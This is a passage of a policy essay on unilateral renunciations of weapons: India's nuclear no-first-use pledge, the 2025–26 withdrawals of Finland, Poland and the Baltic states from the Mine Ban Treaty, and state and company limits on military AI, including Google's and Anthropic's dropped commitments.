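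India went much further in May 2025. It first struck sites it linked to terrorism, including the headquarters of two militant groups in Pakistan's Punjab province. Pakistan responded, and after three nights of escalating drone and missile attacks, India hit airfields in several parts of Pakistan. Sood finds that neither government made nuclear threats. Reports that Pakistan's nuclear command was about to meet did alarm Washington, but Pakistan's defence minister denied that any meeting had taken place. A ceasefire began on 10 May. Two days later, Modi said that "nuclear blackmail" would not deter India from responding to future attacks.

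Between 2008 and 2025 India acquired better long-range conventional weapons, its government became more willing to take risks, and foreign governments became more tolerant of Indian retaliation. Pakistan's nuclear weapons still seem to have limited that retaliation, since India did not send a large ground force into Pakistan in any of these crises. That limit came from Pakistan's first-use policy. India's own pledge would have contributed to it only if India could have destroyed Pakistan's arsenal by using nuclear weapons first, and it almost certainly could not.

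The later crises don't show that India has found a solution. Sood concedes that India's strikes have not changed Pakistan's strategic behaviour, and each round since 2016 has been more violent than the last. The pledge may become more useful as these conventional attacks get larger. A Pakistani commander who sees missiles landing on an air base has to judge whether a nuclear strike will follow, and he is less likely to panic if he believes India won't use nuclear weapons first.

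### Is India acquiring the means for a disarming strike?

Clary and Narang argue that India is developing options for destroying Pakistan's long-range nuclear weapons. By 2018 India's arsenal had grown to an estimated 130 to 140 warheads. It had satellites that could make out objects less than a metre across, drones with a range of 1,000 kilometres, and more accurate missiles. It was also buying Russian S-400 air defence systems, which might intercept some of the Pakistani missiles that survived an Indian attack. Former officers told Clary and Narang that India kept part of its force ready to launch within minutes, although outsiders had long believed that it stored warheads and missiles separately. India needed some of these improvements to deter China, but Clary and Narang think that this can't explain all of them.

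Menon wrote in 2016 that there was a "gray area" in which India might strike first if it were certain that an enemy was about to launch. He added that if Pakistan used battlefield nuclear weapons, India would be free to carry out a "comprehensive first strike" against it.

Rajagopalan replies that Clary and Narang never settle whether India is tempted by this strategy or has already chosen it. Destroying nuclear weapons in retaliation would be consistent with the pledge, so having accurate missiles is weak evidence that India plans to strike first. Retired officers' calls for a new doctrine are, if anything, evidence that the old one still applies. He also disputes the use of a 2010 speech in which Menon appeared to limit the pledge to countries without nuclear weapons. Such a limit would have made no sense, because any nuclear attack on those countries would be first use. Rajagopalan thinks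 the transcript dropped two words, and notes that the foreign ministry has since corrected it.

He is probably right about the speech, and he shows that Menon has consistently defended no first use. But a person can support the pledge and still believe it permits attacking missiles that are about to launch. Menon seems to take that view in his book, though it is hard to reconcile with the 2003 doctrine, which allows nuclear use only "in retaliation against a nuclear attack". The 1999 draft was less restrictive, because an Indian leader could have claimed that an enemy preparing its missiles had already "initiated" the strike.

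Rajagopalan's argument from numbers has weakened since 2020, when India had fewer warheads than Pakistan. SIPRI put India's stockpile at about 190 in January 2026 and Pakistan's at about 170, according to The Telegraph's *India deployed 12 nuclear warheads in a year in unparalleled peacetime move*. But India must also deter China, which has about 620, so it still does not have many warheads to spare for an attack on Pakistan. Clary and Narang themselves call a disarming strike exceptionally difficult, and in a shorter policy brief (2019) they say India is "far from achieving" the ability to carry one out.

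SIPRI also estimated that India had deployed 12 warheads with its operational forces, the first time it had reported any. Deployed warheads make a surprise attack somewhat easier, but they could equally be part of a force designed to strike second. India has been sending missile submarines on patrol since 2018, and a submarine can hardly return to port for its warheads after an enemy attack.

### Why Pakistan does not believe the pledge

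Pakistani officials have long dismissed India's pledge as one that nobody can verify and that India could abandon in a war. Remarks by Indian politicians have given them grounds for doubt. In 2000 a newspaper reported Vajpayee as saying that Pakistan was mistaken if it thought India would wait for it to drop a bomb, although Rajagopalan points out that the abridged official transcript is milder. In August 2019 Defence Minister Rajnath Singh said at Pokhran, the site of the 1998 tests, that India had strictly kept to no first use but that what happened in future would depend on circumstances.

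Singh did not announce a change of policy. Like the ambiguities in China's pledge, his remark may have slightly strengthened deterrence while weakening reassurance.

During the crisis in February 2019, Pakistan's army chief told American officials that India had moved first to deploy nuclear weapons. He may have believed it, or he may have wanted to frighten Washington into restraining India, as Pakistan had tried to do in earlier crises. If Pakistan's military does fear a first strike, it has reason to build more weapons and disperse them earlier in a crisis, which makes accidents and unauthorised use more likely. Clary and Narang warn that this can happen even if India has no plan to attack.

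India's pledge may have had more effect on China, the only other nuclear power with a no-first-use policy. Indian and Chinese soldiers have confronted each other in the Himalayas since 2020, and Sood notes that neither government has made nuclear threats. He can't tell whether the two pledges are the reason. China may have seen no need to threaten a weaker opponent over remote territory.

### Official policy in late 2026

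India has not changed its policy. On 19 October 2026 Manish Tewari, an opposition member of parliament representing India at the United Nations, reaffirmed "credible minimum deterrence with a posture of No First Use". IANS's *India offers to put no-first-use of nuclear weapons commitment into multilateral legal* (2026) reports that he also repeated India's offer to turn the pledge into a binding agreement with other countries. India has also maintained the voluntary halt to nuclear testing that it began in 1998.

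A binding agreement would make the pledge harder to abandon, but it would also require more precise wording. Negotiators would have to decide whether to keep the exception for biological and chemical attacks, and whether a country could ever treat preparations for a launch as an attack. Pakistan would be very unlikely to sign, since it would still need a way to counter the Indian army.

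## The landmine ban and the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Finland destroyed a million anti-personnel mines after joining the Mine Ban Treaty in 2012, and its army is now preparing to buy a million new ones. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all border Russia, which never joined the treaty, and all five left it in the winter of 2025–26. Their withdrawals let us see what reversing a renunciation costs and how long it takes. India does not yet offer such a case, because its politicians have talked for years about dropping their nuclear pledge but have not done so.

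### What the treaty forbids

In 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, which came into force in March 1999. Members may not use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must also destroy the ones they have, clear mined land and help victims. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) defines anti-personnel mines as mines designed to explode in response to a person's presence, proximity or contact.

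Under that definition, armies can still use anti-vehicle mines, which a tank or truck sets off, and command-detonated munitions, which explode only when a soldier triggers them. But the treaty doesn't allow reservations, so Finland could not have joined while keeping an exception for its eastern border.

Russia, China, India, the United States, Iran, Myanmar and both Koreas have stayed out of the landmine ban. In *Legality and Reality*, a brief for the International Centre for Defence and Security in Tallinn, Delval and Rogers (2026) write that Russia has the world's largest stockpile of anti-personnel mines. Finland and its neighbours therefore gave up a weapon that their only likely invader kept in huge numbers.

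Most members of the treaty have done what they promised. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, eliminating more than 55 million mines in total. Greece and Ukraine still hold stocks in breach of the treaty.

### Evidence on military value before 2022

In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published the best-known study of whether anti-personnel mines work. Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier, reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940 for the study and found none in which the mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome. A group of military officers and experts met in Geneva that February and endorsed his conclusions. According to the ICRC's *Anti-personnel mines* (2025), the study also found that even professional armies rarely marked and mapped their minefields as their own doctrine required.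 In December 2004 a panel of senior military experts reaffirmed these findings and said that armies had other ways to deny ground to an enemy or protect anti-vehicle mines from removal.

The ICRC had already concluded in 1994 that the mines should be banned, so it was not a neutral sponsor. Its test was also hard to pass, because few weapons decide wars on their own. A cheap device that delays an infantry company for half a day could be well worth having and still have no visible effect on the outcome of a war.

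In 2002, Congress's auditors, the US Government Accountability Office, reported on the use of landmines in the Gulf War of 1991. American forces had used about 118,000 mines, almost all of them scattered from aircraft. The armed services could not give the auditors any evidence that these mines had killed or injured Iraqi soldiers, destroyed Iraqi equipment or restricted the Iraqis' movement. Landmines caused 81 of the 1,364 American casualties, although the records linked none of these to American mines. Some commanders had been reluctant to use mines because they expected to advance over the same ground.

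The 1991 Gulf War is poor evidence about Finland's problem. The Americans were attacking with complete control of the air, whereas mines are mainly useful to a weaker army trying to slow a stronger one. Nobody had collected good data on the effect of Iraqi losses to mines either, so the US services' lack of evidence doesn't prove that the mines had no effect.

President Bill Clinton championed a treaty early on, but the United States refused to join because it said it still needed mines on the Korean peninsula. North Korea has a very large army within about 50 kilometres of Seoul, and minefields might slow an invasion while reinforcements arrived. In 1996, however, fifteen retired senior officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the Gulf War, told Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible.

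The argument for the Korean exception applies quite well to Finland and the Baltic states, which also face a larger army across a land border and would need time to mobilise and receive help. Anyone who accepted that exception should have expected the ban to make Finland harder to defend. Finnish governments evidently worried about this, because they took fifteen years to join.

### What Finland gave up, and what it bought instead

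Finland helped negotiate the treaty in 1997 but did not join until 2012, and Poland delayed ratification until the same year. In *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk*, Wareham and Lodenius (2025) say that both governments first wanted their armed forces to be confident of finding workable alternatives. Finland finished destroying its million mines in August 2015, and Poland finished destroying a slightly larger stock in April 2016.

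The Finnish mines were simple devices set off by a tripwire or a footstep. The defence company Insta developed a replacement that complies with the treaty, an explosive charge that a soldier can place on the ground or drop from a small drone. It explodes only when an operator presses a button, and Insta's chief executive told Human Rights Watch that nobody can convert it to explode on contact. Wareham and Lodenius put spending on such alternatives at "millions of euros", which is too vague to compare with the price of new mines.

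The operator of a command-detonated charge can check whether a target is a soldier or a farmer before firing, and can let his own side pass, but someone has to keep watching. A buried mine works at night, in fog and after the army that laid it has retreated, and a small army values it largely because it needs no crew. Cheap drones and sensors have made watching a stretch of forest much easier than it was in 2012, so command-detonated charges have probably become a better substitute for mines since Finland chose them. Jamming and bad weather can still block the operator's view.

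### Mines in the war in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed the debate over the landmine ban. That summer and autumn, Ukrainian forces retook more than 6,000 square kilometres around Kharkiv and Kherson. The Russian general Sergei Surovikin then ordered a fortified line more than 800 kilometres long, with trenches, obstacles and dense minefields in several layers. When Ukraine attacked in the summer of 2023, the line slowed its units and wore them down, and Delval and Rogers conclude that it played a significant role in blunting the offensive.

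They discuss landmines in general, however, and the treaty bans only anti-personnel mines. In a mixed minefield, anti-vehicle mines stop the tanks, while anti-personnel mines make it slower and more dangerous for engineers to clear a lane or for infantry to go around. Artillery and drones aimed at the blocked lane also protect the anti-vehicle mines, and the treaty lets members fit those mines with devices that explode when somebody tampers with them. A treaty member could have built much of the Surovikin Line legally.

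The banned anti-personnel mines probably mattered more as the war went on. After losing armoured vehicles in the first weeks of their offensive, Ukrainian units often advanced in small groups on foot, which anti-vehicle mines do little to stop. Nobody has published a convincing estimate of how much each type contributed. The 2023 fighting is strong evidence that minefields help a defender, but weaker evidence that a defender needs anti-personnel mines.

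Ukraine's behaviour is perhaps better evidence. It has used these mines since 2022 despite the treaty's ban, accepted more from the United States in 2024, and now makes its own. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that some are 3D-printed and others are dropped by drones. A government that depends on foreign goodwill would hardly keep breaking a humanitarian treaty for a weapon its soldiers found useless. But mines are cheap, and an army short of men will use almost anything that might help, so Ukraine's choice doesn't show that they help very much.

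Tollefsen and Evans, weapons specialists at the ICRC, argue in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare* (2025) that technology has greatly reduced the mines' military relevance. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, asked how mines could protect anyone against drone attacks, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. Mines can't stop drones, but they can still be used against the soldiers who have to enter a town on foot to capture it. A stronger argument for her position is that drones can now find and kill those soldiers without mines.

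### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

A withdrawal from the treaty takes effect six months after the state notifies the United Nations, but a state in an armed conflict at that point remains bound until the conflict ends. Ukraine therefore could not withdraw, and in July 2025 it told the UN that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty instead.

The treaty doesn't mention suspension. Ukraine's foreign ministry argued that nobody could have foreseen the present circumstances when Ukraine signed and ratified it. Delval and Rogers read this as an appeal to a general rule of treaty law, under which a fundamental change of circumstances can sometimes release a state from its obligations. They find the argument hard to sustain, since the treaty was written to restrain the use of mines in war.

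At a meeting in Geneva in December 2025, the other members declared that the treaty does not allow suspension (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). Ukraine did not attend. It has continued to make and lay mines, and nobody has punished it. Another member could try to bring a legal case, but it would first have to show that the treaty lets members act against breaches that did not directly harm them.

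The treaty therefore restricted Ukraine less than its text suggests. Ukraine also always had mines. Liang (2025) reports in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* that Ukraine still had about 4.3 million Soviet-era mines in November 2024, when it was promising to destroy them.

### Five countries leave

The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal on 18 March 2025. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, announced on 1 April that Finland also intended to withdraw. The five parliaments approved the withdrawals within months.

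| Country | Joined | Notified the UN | Left the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The four ministers said that threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased. They wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice to potentially use new weapons systems and solutions", and promised to keep protecting civilians as the laws of war require. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs cited "defence needs in the deteriorated security environment" in *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025), and said that Finland would continue to support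 the treaty's humanitarian goals.

Defense Magazine's *The Baltics Exit the Ottawa Treaty* (2026) presents the fuller military argument that if mines slow a Russian invasion, NATO has longer to send help. None of the statements above claims that mines would stop an invasion. The delay matters because these countries have few soldiers and long borders, and the Baltic states have little territory to retreat into. The Russian army is bigger and free to use mines itself, so the defence ministries regard a ban that binds only their side as a strategic disadvantage.

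The Baltic governments have planned a defensive belt up to 50 kilometres deep along their borders with Russia and Belarus. Construction crews have installed the first bunkers and anti-tank barriers. The plan includes anti-personnel mines, but soldiers would lay them only once fighting had begun.

Delval and Rogers also think that the governments wanted to leave while they still legally could. An official in Tallinn or Warsaw could see that Ukraine was unable to legally leave the treaty while at war, and that any country that waited for war would be unable to leave too. Delval and Rogers add that public withdrawals may help deter Russia by showing a willingness to fight.

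Wareham and Lodenius, who oppose the withdrawals, similarly think the governments mainly wanted to show that they would do everything possible to defend their countries. If so, the signal is rather weak. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and has a large conscript army, and a Russian planner who discounted both would probably not be swayed by Finland's return to landmines.

### The case for staying

The first objection from opponents of withdrawal is that mines harm civilians. A mine explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it, and it can stay dangerous for decades. People in Finland and Poland still ask the authorities to clear mines and unexploded shells from the Second World War. Any mines Finland laid to defend itself would be on its own territory, so most of the civilian victims would be Finns.

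However, that harm depends on a war. Mines in storage injure almost nobody, and Colonel Riku Mikkonen of the Finnish army says troops will train with inert ones in peacetime. He also says the army would record where it laid live mines and remove them afterwards. The ICRC's historical study gives some reason to doubt this, since armies under attack have seldom kept such records properly.

Mines that destroy themselves after a set time would reduce the danger, although some fail to self-destruct. It isn't clear that Finland will buy them. Portal Obronny's *Finlandia kupuje milion min przeciwpiechotnych. Uszczelnia granicę z Rosją* describes advanced mines with remote control and self-destruction. But Militarnyi's *Finland to Begin Purchasing and Manufacturing Anti-Personnel Mines in 2026* says the first mines will be simple and cheap, and that the army will consider automatic neutralisation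 later. Mikkonen describes tripwire and pressure mines like those Finland used to have.

Opponents argue that the mines add too little military value to justify the harm. Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines, calls their value against an invader "negligible" in its *Frequently asked questions*, citing the ICRC study. This goes further than the study, which found their value limited. The document also doesn't address Ukraine, where both armies use the mines heavily.

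The legal objection is harder to dismiss. If a state can leave a humanitarian treaty when danger approaches, the treaty protects civilians mainly in places where nobody expects to fight. Lithuania had already left the convention banning cluster munitions in March 2025. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the withdrawals from the landmine ban risked undermining two decades of law that had saved countless lives, and 101 Nobel laureates, including the former Polish president Lech Wałęsa, warned against them. The ban's remaining members were milder, expressing "regret" in their December report, which New Zealand, speaking for several countries, criticized as too weak.

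No country besides the five has completed a withdrawal so far, and the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the treaty in 2025. Lebanon deposited its accession on 1 May 2026, during a conflict, and became bound by the treaty on 1 November, according to Landmine Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026). The treaty had 166 members before the five left and now has 162.

New mine production may damage the ban more than the loss of five members. Wareham and Lodenius say the number of producing countries had fallen from dozens to about a dozen, partly because of the treaty. Polish officials have talked of exporting mines to allies, and Mikkonen thinks Poland and the Baltic states might buy Finnish ones. Once European companies depend on these orders, governments will find it harder to rejoin the treaty.

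### Who is being hurt now

Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and 1,955 of them died. Civilians made up 84 percent of the casualties whose status was known, and half of the civilians whose ages were recorded were children. Human Rights Watch published these figures in November 2026 with a warning about new mine use and the five withdrawals.

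The withdrawals can't have caused this increase, since the first three took effect four days before the end of the year and none of the five countries was at war. Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, as people returned home there after the fall of the Assad government. Neither country belongs to the treaty. The total also includes victims of unexploded shells and bombs. Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026) reports that improvised mines, many of them used by armed groups that no treaty has stopped, caused 1,530 casualties, more than any other type of device.

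Ukraine may be the most heavily mined country in the world, but it recorded only 275 casualties in 2025. Much of the mined land is near the front, where few civilians can go. Judging by Syria's figures, casualties may rise when civilians return.

### American reversals

The United States has never been bound by the treaty, but several administrations have limited their own use of mines. These limits have changed under almost every president since Barack Obama.

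| Year | President | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Obama | No new production, and no use outside the Korean peninsula |
| 2020 | Trump | Use allowed anywhere if the mines destroy or deactivate themselves |
| 2022 | Biden | Obama's limits restored, with Korea again excepted |
| 2024 | Biden | Anti-personnel mines sent to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump | Limits lifted again |

The Department of Defense's 2020 *Landmine Policy* called landmines "a vital tool" against large enemy forces early in a war, and said that earlier restrictions had created a critical gap in capability. On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, whose department the administration had renamed the Department of War, signed a memorandum that made much the same argument. The Department of War (2025) wrote that mines slow enemy troops and steer them into places where American weapons can hit them, so American forces need fewer soldiers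 and less ammunition.

The memorandum removed all geographic limits and let senior regional commanders approve the use of mines. It kept the restriction that American forces may use only mines that destroy themselves within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates them if this fails. Hegseth asked for a new policy within 90 days, and these rules were to apply until he signed it.

Washington's record of using mines suggests that it gave up little by accepting the earlier limits. Abramson reports that after staying out of the treaty, it used banned mines only once before 2025, in Afghanistan in 2002. In 2014 it had just over 3 million stockpiled, according to Just Security, a legal website, and it had made none since 1997. But the Pentagon describes a situation in which US forces must defend ground against a stronger army, and they had not had to do that in those years.

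American forces may have dropped anti-vehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026, according to the 2026 Landmine Monitor, the ban campaign's annual report, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). The White House declined to comment. The United States is not a member of the treaty, which in any case does not ban anti-vehicle mines.

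The United States kept its mines, so each president could reverse the landmine policy with a memorandum. Finland, which had destroyed its mines, now has to find a manufacturer for new ones.

### The price of new mines

Finland expects to pay about €100 million for a million mines. Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million* reports that the army considers about six Finnish companies capable of making them. The army wants to sign contracts by the end of 2027 and start production by 2028. The full order will arrive only in the 2030s, according to European Pravda, a Ukrainian news site.

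Producing mines is taking longer than officials first suggested. *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (Lehto 2025), a Reuters report from July 2025, said Finland and Lithuania were set to begin production the following year. Even for a simple device like a tripwire mine, an army has to choose a design, hold a tender and find suppliers of detonators and explosives. The ban's success also makes it harder for withdrawing states to buy mines abroad, since many of their usual partners are still bound by the treaty and can't sell them.

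Poland has larger plans and intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from domestic manufacturers. At the Finnish price, they would cost about €1.5 billion. Geekweek Interia's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony* reports that Poland was still consulting companies in July 2026, although production might begin by the end of the year.

When Poland's withdrawal took effect in February, Prime Minister Donald Tusk said Poland aimed to be able to mine its eastern borders within 48 hours of a threat, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland and Lithuania set to produce anti-personnel mines*. Poland had by then destroyed its anti-personnel mines and had not ordered new ones. For some time, any minefield it laid would therefore have to consist mainly of anti-vehicle mines, which it could have laid without leaving the treaty.

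Poland is also buying anti-tank mines. In April 2026 it ordered 360,000 for about $936 million, with delivery between 2027 and 2029, as Interfax's *Польша закупит противотанковые мины для дистанционного минирования на $936 млн* reports. They cost about $2,600 each, and the order is worth roughly eight times Finland's planned purchase of anti-personnel mines. Spending is an imperfect measure of military importance, because destroying a tank takes a more powerful mine than injuring a person. Still, Poland's largest mine contract so far is for a type the treaty never restricted.

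### What membership cost

No member of the Mine Ban Treaty has clearly lost territory because it lacked anti-personnel mines. Ukraine has lost a great deal of territory, but it had millions of the mines and used them. Russia has not invaded Finland, Poland or the Baltic states, which all belong to NATO. As with other renunciations, their safety so far is weak evidence of how much danger they were in.

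The €100 million is more than Finland lost by destroying its old mines, since some of them would have needed replacing by now anyway. Finland also stopped paying to store and maintain them. But it had to pay to destroy the stock and develop substitutes, which it can keep using alongside the new mines. Even the full €100 million is less than 2 percent of Finland's annual defence spending.

The delay in getting new mines may be a greater disadvantage. Finland has had no anti-personnel mines since 2015 and will not have new ones before 2028, a gap of about thirteen years. Until 2022 this probably did it almost no harm, because hardly anyone expected a Russian attack. Since then, Finland has been without mines while its governments have been most worried about one.

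Invented numbers can illustrate what the gap might cost Finland. If Finland faces a 4 percent chance of a Russian ground attack between 2022 and 2030, and the attack would do €100 billion of damage, the expected loss is €4 billion. Going without anti-personnel mines then costs Finland €20 million if they would have reduced the damage by half a percent, or €200 million, twice the price of the new stock, if they would have reduced it by 5 percent. Somebody who accepts the ICRC study will choose a figure near half a percent, and the Finnish army presumably believes one closer to 5 percent. The calculation leaves out deterrence, because anti-personnel mines seem unlikely to decide whether Russia attacks a NATO member. It also leaves out the civilians the mines would kill, so it overstates the cost of going without mines.

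The legal part of the reversal was quick. Finland left the treaty a little over nine months after Orpo's announcement, and six of those months were the notice period. New mines will take about three years from the announcement if the army can start production in 2028. General Wheeler gave a similar estimate in 1969 for reopening the American biological weapons plant.

If a war begins during the notice period, the state cannot leave the treaty until the war is over. Poland, for example, would have remained bound if Russia had attacked it in January 2026, five months after Poland gave notice. A cautious government therefore has to leave well before it is sure that it needs to. All five states left in peacetime, and at least some of them might have stayed if they could have withdrawn after an invasion. But a treaty that allowed this would have done little to protect civilians, since members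 could have left as soon as they wanted to use mines.

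## Limits on military and frontier AI adopted without rivals, 2012 to 2026

Finland destroyed a million mines that its army knew how to use. No government has given up anything comparable in artificial intelligence. Several have promised to keep humans in charge of certain decisions, but they mostly intended to do that anyway. AI companies have gone further by refusing some military uses of their models and delaying the training of new ones.

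A company that refuses to sell software for a weapon may lose a valuable contract, but its government loses nothing if the army can buy similar software from a competitor. When a government gives up the weapon itself, its army has to do without it.

### What states have promised

| Step | Who made it | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Directive on autonomous weapons, 2012, revised 2023 | United States alone | No planned weapon, but it added reviews |
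| Human control of nuclear use, 2022 | United States, Britain and France, without their rivals | Automated launch, which none of them planned |
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | United States and China together | The same, in narrower words |
| Talks on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Members of the UN conventional weapons convention | Nothing so far |

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A drone is not an autonomous weapon if its operator chooses every target, and autonomous weapons don't have to use AI.

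In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which sets conditions on autonomous weapons but does not ban them, though it is often described as a ban. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate". Senior officials must review most such weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Some systems are exempt from review, including supervised defences that shoot down incoming missiles. The 2023 revision kept this structure, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews when the military urgently needs a weapon.

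The United States adopted the directive without waiting for Russia or China, but it's hard to find anything the country gave up. The reviews take time, and they may discourage officers from proposing weapons that would not pass. But American troops would not want to fight beside a weapon that failed review because it couldn't reliably tell friend from enemy. The directive may even have made autonomous weapons easier to develop, since engineers now know what they have to show.

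The United States, Britain and France gave up something more definite when they promised, in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. Automation could help a nuclear state mainly by ensuring retaliation after an attack had killed its leaders. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, for that purpose. The three Western states already had a good substitute, because they keep missile submarines at sea whose human crews can retaliate after such an attack.

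In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same promise. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join them. China had matched a promise that its rivals made first, but gave up little by doing so. The joint statement also covers less than the Western one. It mentions only the decision, not the information behind it, so it would still allow a leader to have just two minutes to act on a warning produced entirely by software.

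### The November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons

The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers, ended a five-day review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026. They agreed that a group of government experts would spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons and would recommend whether it should be legally binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

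About 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in Business Standard. Any of the convention's 128 members can block a decision. Russia's objection to the rules of procedure also forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, but that was in a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority was enough to pass it.

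The conference set no new limits on building autonomous weapons. The laws of war still apply to these weapons, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. The ICRC wants a binding treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest.

Some observers and former officers now suggest negotiating outside the convention. Supporters of the landmine ban did this in the 1990s and produced a strong treaty that the largest military powers never joined. Those powers would probably stay out of a similar treaty on autonomous weapons. For a country that borders Russia, joining would then be a real unilateral renunciation, unlike anything governments have accepted so far.

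### Google's pledge on weapons, 2018 to 2025

In 2018, Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In June it published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

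The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including the data company Palantir, so the military kept the capability that Google's employees had objected to. The contract Google lost was small by the company's standards.

In October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. Microsoft won the contract, but the Pentagon cancelled it in 2021 after a long legal fight. Google won a share of the replacement in 2022, while its pledge was still in force. The pledge therefore cost Google much less than $10 billion.

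In February 2025 Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who heads its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that a global competition for AI leadership was under way and that democracies should lead in AI. They wanted companies and governments to work together on national security. Google could reverse the pledge by editing a web page because it had kept its engineers and models.

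### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Later versions of the policy let it relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same dangerous capabilities without them, but the basic commitment didn't depend on what competitors did.

The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. A proposal for an international pause, summarised by Fudan University in Shanghai, rests on a similar argument. It calls for leading laboratories in several countries to stop together, with verification, on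 the grounds that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without making AI development much safer.

This argument works only if competitors would gain more from the pause than they would learn from it. It is strongest for a long pause by a company that is barely ahead. For a short pause, the loss depends on how quickly rivals are moving and how much useful safety work the company does in the meantime.

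Anthropic never had to stop training under its old promise, so we can't tell what the company would have lost by keeping it. Dropping the promise made Anthropic's other promises somewhat less credible, because the company abandoned it before keeping it required a sacrifice.

### The Pentagon contract

Three days after the new policy took effect, Anthropic, which had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, lost its place as a Pentagon supplier. It had refused to drop a different restriction, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the Pentagon insisted on the freedom to put any technology it acquired to any lawful use.

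TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because current models were too unreliable to make lethal decisions safely. The company could therefore change its position if the models improve.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had reserved for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it.

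Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August, ruling that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case about a separate rule. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but said its motives did not matter under this rule.

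Within hours of Hegseth's decision, another supplier, OpenAI, announced an agreement to provide its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said that it too ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. However, the contract language it published allowed use for all lawful purposes, and barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The relevant policy, Directive 3000.09, allows autonomous weapons that pass review, and the Pentagon could loosen OpenAI's limit by rewriting that directive.

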